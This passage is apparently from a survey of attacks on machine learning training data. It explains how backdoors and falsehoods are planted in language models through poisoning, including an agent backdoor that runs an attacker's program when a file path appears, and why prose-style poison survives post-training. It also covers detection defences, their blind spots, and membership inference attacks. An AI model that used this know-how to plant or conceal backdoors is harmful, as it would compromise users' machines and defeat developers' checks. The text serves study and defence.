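Here p is the probability that a model gives to each token in turn. If every token gets a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If the text turns into gibberish and every token gets a probability of 1 in 250, the perplexity is 250. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

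The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The experiments included no number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could lie anywhere from just over 100 to 250. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. They worked about equally well on the 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016%. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that defenders should stop relying on dataset size alone for protection.

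The clean data does not weaken the poison. Larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues think may offset the dilution. Rare triggers may also persist for the same reason that some word scores do in SpamBayes. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, its score depends only on the spam that contains it, however much other mail the filter trains on. A trigger phrase is also absent from clean text, so clean text gives the model few direct corrections to what it has learned about the phrase. A neural network is more complicated than a table of word scores because all its weights are shared, but this similarity would explain why an attacker needs few poisoned documents to plant a rare trigger.

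Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples were about equally likely to switch languages, whatever the percentage. But when many poisoned examples fell into the same training step, the attack needed more of them in total, possibly because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

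The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of the training steps mattered more. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, making the steps 16 times smaller raised the number required from 20 to 90.

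### Whether a planted behaviour lasts

Further training on clean data may remove a backdoor before anyone uses the model. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero.

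They also imitated the part of post-training that suppresses unwanted behaviour, using German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training almost eliminated it in Pythia. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the defender because the corrective examples, though they lacked the trigger, addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what to look for may have no such examples. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

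Graf and colleagues tested the persistence of a planted preference instead of a backdoor. They pretrained models on text in which 0.1% of the tokens came from short dialogues favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring Boeing than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of rivals.

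| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining planted the preference about equally well in models of every size, but instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests, removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each rivalry had only 20 test pairs, so the figures for the two largest models are too close to zero to show much about what remains. If the trend continued, planted preferences of this kind would be a small problem for today's models, which are hundreds of times larger.

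In the more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a much more harmful target. They built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and tried to make them download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. This would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three clean stages of post-training.

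The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular company. This path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything on the machine. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of test requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. It behaved normally on requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests showed no sign of the backdoor.

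The wording of the poison greatly affected the attack's success. Some documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that the command belongs with such paths. At the largest size, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can overwrite a learned way of responding but does not change what the model has learned as a fact. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like any other documentation.

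These results don't settle whether size protects a model. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference and compared probabilities, while Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and gave the agent 32 chances to produce it. The two studies also used different post-training. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but this is an extrapolation, because frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than the largest model they tested, which had 4 billion parameters.

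They also do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents in their corpus. They also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, and the effect was far weaker. Even so, a 1.4% rate is worrying for an operator whose agent handles thousands of requests a day. The constant number that Souly and colleagues found applies so far to simple behaviours, most of which they measured before any post-training.

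### Planted falsehoods

Someone who wants to spread a false claim doesn't need a trigger, because they want every user who asks about the subject to get the wrong answer. For example, the experiment in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) replaced a small part of a model's training data with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the research, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers.

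Poisoning can do harm beyond wrong answers to direct questions, because people also use models to summarise and make decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per fact, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

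Tian and Rizoiu then tested the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was among four of the cities. With poisoned models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. So a model can fail nearly every direct question about a fact and still lead to the right decision most of the time. But some models that preferred the true capital when asked directly still pushed the program towards the false one, so checking a model's answers to factual questions can miss poisoning.

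They repeated the test with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After models were trained on 100 passages based on the posts, 15 of their 36 accounts of the fires claimed there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the questions had not mentioned arson. The models often repeated the claim about arrests without reproducing the number from the posts.

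Both experiments took models that had already finished pretraining and trained them further on text containing a fairly high concentration of false statements. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the additional training text. A falsehood spread thinly through a web corpus would probably have less effect, because a well-known fact, unlike a rare trigger, is supported by plenty of accurate text in the same corpus.

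### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly, to protect their work or to hold back AI. Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of object. Like the feature collisions described earlier, it relies on the difference between what people see and what a network computes.

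Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, supplies website owners with an endless stream of corrupted text, mostly computer code with subtle errors, to feed to the programs that collect training data. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities, describes a service that depends on its developer, who keeps releasing new versions of the generator. Most participants in the related forum promote, discuss or question the service. In the AI-related communities studied, data poisoning accounts for only 4.6% of actions against AI, far less than altering images so that models cannot easily learn from them.

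A campaign of this type faces a harder task than an attacker with a backdoor. It wants to make models worse in general, and for that the share of poison matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models with different amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

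relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants that Halder and colleagues fitted to the results. In a simple smooth model of training, a would be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Their measured exponent was not a whole number, and the explanation they propose gives a value below 2, which means that small amounts of poison do more damage than the simple model predicts. The damage still shrinks with the share, so adding clean text makes the same amount of faulty code less harmful. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, extra clean text made almost no difference.

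News reports about successful poisoning often describe chatbots repeating false text from a live web search, not models trained on poisoned data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is too fast for a new round of pretraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search. Live search probably also explains why an AI search summary from DuckDuckGo falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, an example mentioned in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which covers a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that promotes poisoning. In such cases the false text affects answers only while the search tool keeps finding it, and the developer can fix the problem without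 retraining the model.

Landymore wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear how many websites would adopt Poison Fountain and whether AI companies could easily filter out its text. There still seems to be no published evidence that Poison Fountain, Nightshade or any other protest has damaged a production model by poisoning its training data. Developers rarely disclose what they train on or what they filter out, so outsiders would struggle to detect such damage.

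## Detecting and limiting poisoning

Developers can look for poison more thoroughly than outsiders because they have the training data and the model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by when they run. Filters that run before training need only the data. Defences that run during training need control of the training process, and those that examine a finished model usually need its weights and a small set of trusted examples.

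### Checking the data before training

A provenance record lists where each item of training data came from and who has handled it since. If the developer finds poisoned data, they can trace it and remove everything else from the same source. This works only if the source reliably indicates whether the data is poisoned. An attacker can plant a comment on a respected news site, and the record will still list a reputable source.

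Some image datasets use cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, to detect swapped pictures. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, not that the file was clean then. If an attacker added a falsehood to a Wikipedia page just before software copied the page, the copy would still get a valid hash.

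Outlier removal assumes that poison looks unusual, as the ten files with a value of 24 did in the malware example. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison to pass the common filters. Adding 3% poisoned data to a spam dataset raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks, which weren't designed to evade filters, failed against the same defences, so outlier removal mainly stops attackers who don't expect it. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter deleted 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, while deleting 500 at random would have caught 200.

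Filters for text have the same weakness. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language model that reviewed the examples. Each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where an odd word marks the poison. The researchers then made a subtler poison that biases a model in favor of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. Neither filter caught more than 6% of it, even when the language model had a full description of the attack.

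In the main tests, however, the whole fine-tuning set was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned data, so an attacker who controls only a small part of it would probably achieve less. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the finished model. When they asked models directly about their favourite things, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

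### Limiting the damage during training

Robust statistics are estimates that a few extreme values cannot move far. The malware filter set its boundary using averages. If it used medians, adding ten files to 100 benign ones would move the benign median by only about five places in the ranking, however extreme their values. Researchers have extended this idea to whole models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a training algorithm that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced. The proof relies on assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. It also does not guarantee the result for any particular input, so an attacker who targets a single file may still succeed.

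Deep Partition Aggregation gives a guarantee for each input. A fixed rule assigns every training record to one of, say, 50 parts. The rule depends only on the record itself (for images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values), so adding a record cannot move others to different parts. The developer trains one model on each part, and the 50 models vote on every input.

Suppose 35 models vote "frog" and 15 vote "aeroplane". A poisoned record that an attacker adds ends up in one part, so at worst it changes one vote, which makes the result 34 to 16. After nine such records it is 26 to 24, and "frog" still wins. A tenth could produce a tie, which a fixed rule then breaks. In general,

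certified number = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the rule for ties favours the runner-up and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee holds however the poison looks or works. It counts records that an attacker adds or deletes. An edited record counts twice, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another, so a certificate of nine covers only four edits.

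The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a fiftieth of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. The individual models were right 56% of the time and the vote 70%, whereas networks trained on all the photos commonly exceed 90%. For half of the test photos, the vote was correct and nine poisoned records could not change it. Nine records are 0.018% of the training set, and fewer than the roughly 50 images used in the feature-collision attack on a fully trained network.

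Using too many models can weaken the defense because each has too little data to learn from. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56%, and the number of poisoned records that predictions for half of the photos were guaranteed to withstand fell to five. Training 50 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, or 1.5 minutes each, but every later prediction requires running all 50. Guarantees are much stronger against an attacker who can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the photos. Against such an attacker, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy, and predictions for half of the test photos were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels.

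*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote also limits backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each record to train several models. There may be little room for further improvement, because if the hypothesis in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

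Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on a different 100 examples of requests that call for a software tool. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to cause a wrong tool call. But the response time on one graphics processor rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, and only running the copies in parallel would bring it back down. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies come from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

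### Finding poison in the learned features

A poisoned network can give two images the same label because of different features. For example, it may recognise a real speed limit sign by its appearance, but also label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because it has a sticker on it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference to detect poisoning. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the outputs of its last hidden layer for every training example, and sorts the examples with the same label into clusters. A class that splits clearly into two clusters may contain poisoned examples, so the defender inspects it further.

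*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) gives each example a score instead:

score = ((φ(x) − m) · v)²

Here φ(x) is the example's features, m the average features of its class, and v the direction in which the class varies most. Suppose 950 genuine images lie at 0 along v and 50 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so the genuine images score 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poisoned images, and errors on triggered inputs fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

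Both methods assume that poisoned and genuine examples lie apart in feature space, but an attacker can prevent this. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral method searched 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, even though the researchers had restricted the search to the correct class. Draganov and colleagues applied both methods to their subtle poison, using features from a separate text model. After this filtering, the poison still worked about as well as it did when they deleted a random tenth of the data.

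### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Malware scanners can find malicious code in the model's files, but they can't find a backdoor that is a behaviour the model has learned (Microsoft, *detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The defender can instead try to work out the trigger from the model.

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced this approach for image classifiers. For each label, the defender computes the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images of every other class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's label should be unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier test:

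anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the smallest changes for ten labels have sizes 20, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 67 and the MAD is 5. The label with size 20 then has an index of 6.3, which is above a common cut-off of 2, and no other label has an index above 1.3.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images of any class, and the computation it needs grows with the number of classes, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). It can find "triggers" that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), one reconstructed pattern looked like an aeroplane, so "aeroplane" was a reasonable label for images containing it. The search can also get stuck before it reaches the real trigger.

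Language models make the search much harder because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and the defender doesn't know what output the attacker wants. BAIT, a method from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, by looking for text in which each token follows the last with unusually high probability. ICLScan, also from 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, because poisoned models pick up such backdoors more readily than clean models do.

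Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that models memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. These often contain poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It tests pieces of these strings as triggers. With a real trigger in the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from its usual answer, and the other words in the prompt have little influence on how the model processes the trigger.
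4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates, and reports a backdoor if they differ enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produce a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. The table compares detection rates on most of the fixed-sentence models.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
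| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless it was given the attacker's sentence. The BAIT rates look like fractions with denominators of 7 and 13, so each may include a clean model.

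The new scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a test that small cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a public model library. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about ten false alarms for each backdoor it found.

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it, which leaves almost nothing for the scanner to collect in its first step. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors that respond to an input's length rather than its content, though it raised no false alarms on clean models. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning,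 such as "the year is 2028". The attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method detected every backdoor tested, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false positives, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The defender needs comparable clean models, and for one model family the threshold was based on a single clean model.

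### Retraining on clean data

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can add it to correctly labelled examples and train the model to ignore it. Without the trigger, the defender can only continue training on trusted data and hope that the backdoor fades. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continued training completely removed backdoors triggered by news headlines from after a certain date, but other backdoors survived. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training failed to remove backdoors and training against harmful prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

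### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, and no such test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model's decision flips.

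An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that a tester who can only query the model won't detect. The attacker makes the classifier check whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and flip its decision if it does. If the signature scheme is secure, no such tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ without the signing key. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

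A tester with white-box access, which here includes the training data, might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore used models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the real data but draws these numbers from a rigged distribution. For one type of model, random Fourier features, distinguishing the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. For networks with a single hidden layer, the proof relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a small, densely connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph (the planted clique problem).

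The white-box proof covers only these simple models and assumes that the attacker controls the training, not just some of the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this assumption matters, because an attacker who only poisons labels cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from them. If a model can learn the rule from poisoned labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

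Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. With a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50%. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which are usually unavailable. The proof also does not cover poisoned examples whose inputs the attacker has optimised to carry the secret.

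A defender could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways:

- The client can demand a mathematical proof that the provider ran the agreed training correctly, with random numbers that the provider could not rig. This is expensive, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the provider to design the training.
- The client can train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
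- The client can add random noise to every input, which disrupts small triggers. The client has to know how large the attacker's changes can be, and enough noise to stop large ones may make the model useless.

Goldwasser and others followed up in 2025 with a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko calls it the natural response when a defender cannot get representative examples of triggers.

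### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests it on past applications that the company has not seen, and the classifier does well. The company then secretly sells customers advice on how to guarantee approval by changing the last digits of the amount they request.

As in *BadNets*, the test misses the backdoor because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger. If one application in a million contained it by chance, a test on 10,000 applications would have about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, a single wrong decision would lower measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which the bank would put down to ordinary error. Robustness tests that make small random changes to applications would also miss a signature backdoor, because a random change has a negligible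 chance of producing a valid signature.

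## How a classifier reveals who was in its training data

Even if the company that trains the bank's loan classifier is honest, the model can leak information about the real people whose applications it was trained on. A model is usually more confident about the examples it learned from than about new ones. In an attack called membership inference, someone uses this difference to try to infer whether a particular person's application was in the training data.

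### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game:

1. A trainer draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set, and if it lands tails, a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, including its correct label, and can query the model.
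4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

A blind guess wins half the time. Yeom and colleagues measure how much better an attacker does:

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

Here a positive is a record the attacker calls a member. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

The attacker already has the whole record, so a successful attack reveals only that the record was in the training set. That is harmless for a photo of a frog, but not when the people in the training set have something private in common. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that learns suitable drug doses from patients with a certain disease. Anyone who finds out that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and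 Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, add the examples of mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes. If a model is trained on a complete national census, membership reveals nothing private because everyone is in the data.

### From a loss threshold to shadow models

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests membership. In the simplest attack, the attacker calls a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. If a classifier gets 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones right, this attack has a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 80% and an advantage of 0.2. Yeom and colleagues proved a general version for an attacker who guesses "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss:

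advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

B is the largest possible loss. The difference in the numerator measures overfitting, which is when a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to other cases.

Shokri and colleagues had already developed a more elaborate attack. The attacker trains several imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on data similar to the target's. The attacker then collects each shadow model's outputs on records that were in its training set and on others that were not, and labels them "in" or "out". These labelled outputs are used to train another classifier to recognize whether a record was in a model's training set, and the attacker applies it to the target's outputs.

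Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on a model that Google's cloud service had trained on the purchases of 10,000 shoppers, to sort them into 100 shopping styles. Half of the test records came from the training data, and 93.5% of the records that the attack flagged as members really were. The attacker doesn't need real data. The researchers also built artificial shoppers by starting with a random record and keeping changes that made the target model more confident, which took 156 queries per record on average. With shadow models trained on these records, 90% of the flagged records were still members, but the attack found only about half of the members instead of nearly all.

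When the same service sorted shoppers into only two styles, the attack's precision fell to 50.5%, hardly better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues argue that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training data. But the 100-class model was also much more overfitted. Its accuracy dropped from 99.9% on training records to 65.9% on new ones, while the two-class model's dropped only to 98.4%.

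An operator might try to stop these attacks by returning only the label, without the scores. In a separate test on a neural network, this lowered the attack's precision from 87% to 60% on the shopping data and from 77% to 67% on hospital records. But an attacker can estimate the hidden confidence by adding random noise to a record many times and counting how often the label stays the same. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), attacks of this type used 10,000 queries and came within four percentage points of attacks that use the scores. According to *OSLO* (2024), label-only attacks typically need many queries and identify few training records when the false positive rate must be low.

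### Why average accuracy misleads

The attack's precision depends on the base rate, as a spam filter's does. The figures for the 100-class shopping model imply a false positive rate of about 7%. If only 1% of the people an attacker asks about were in the training set, precision would drop from 93.5% to about 13%.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that an attack with better-than-chance average accuracy can still fail to identify members confidently. They trained a classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 photos and used the other half as non-members. Guessing that every photo with a loss below a threshold was a member gave the right answer 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% were members. Many photos are so easy that any good model has a low loss on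 them, even if it wasn't trained on them. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack can rule out membership but cannot confidently confirm it.

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is a threat, because it identifies some users with certainty. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that level, the loss-threshold attack found no members.

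### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues improved on earlier attacks by asking how surprising the model's confidence is for one particular record. They first convert p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label, to a different scale:

φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a logistic regression this recovers z, the sum before the model squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. On this scale, the scores that different models give to the same record roughly follow a bell curve, which an attacker can describe with just an average and a standard deviation. The attack then works as follows:

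1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that about half of them have trained on the record and half have not.
2. The attacker calculates the average and standard deviation of φ for the record, separately for these two groups of models.
3. The attacker queries the target model and calculates its φ for the record.
4. The attacker divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.

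Suppose φ for a record averages 4 in models that trained on it and 2 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model gives 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 98.9%. The likelihood ratio is

e^(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

The score is therefore about 20 times more likely if the record was in the training set than if it wasn't. The odds of membership also depend on how common members are among the candidates, so they aren't necessarily 20 to 1. If 1% of the candidates are members, the odds before the query are 1 to 99. The score raises them to about 20 to 99, or about a 17% chance of membership.

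A stricter attacker could flag only records that score above 5.1. This record scores above 5.1 on 0.1% of models that haven't trained on it and about 14% of models that have. If every candidate record behaved like this one and 1% were members, 58% of the flagged records would be members.

The table compares attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Carlini and colleagues ran all the attacks under the same conditions, and half of the records were members.

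| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Attack that makes confident guesses only for outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

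The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy in the table but finds far more members than the loss threshold. The likelihood-ratio attack succeeds partly by also querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photo, since the target had trained on such copies. Without them, it found 5.6% of CIFAR-10 members instead of 8.4%.

The attacker needs data similar to the target model's training data, but it doesn't have to be the same data. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training photos did not overlap with the target's, although it found fewer members when the photos came from a different source. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models that have not trained on the record being tested, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whose record to test. This version found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10.

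### Cheaper attacks

The main attack by Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models. They took about six minutes to train a small image classifier, so training 256 takes roughly a day. Training even one more copy of a large language model can be too expensive.

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a method that needs no shadow models. The attacker collects the target's scores on records known not to be in the training set, then trains another model to predict a threshold for each record, such as the score that only 0.1% of comparable non-members would exceed. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) presents RMIA, which, according to Jebreel and colleagues, needs only one to four extra models but many more queries. They still consider both methods computationally demanding, partly because the extra model in quantile regression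 needs a lot of tuning.

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replace the shadow models with similar inputs. They estimate how the target would score a photo it had not trained on by querying it with lookalikes, either real photos from outside the training set or variations made by an image generator. If the photo scores much higher than its lookalikes, it was probably in the training set. The lookalikes must not be too close to the photo, because a model that has memorised it also gives high scores to near-copies.

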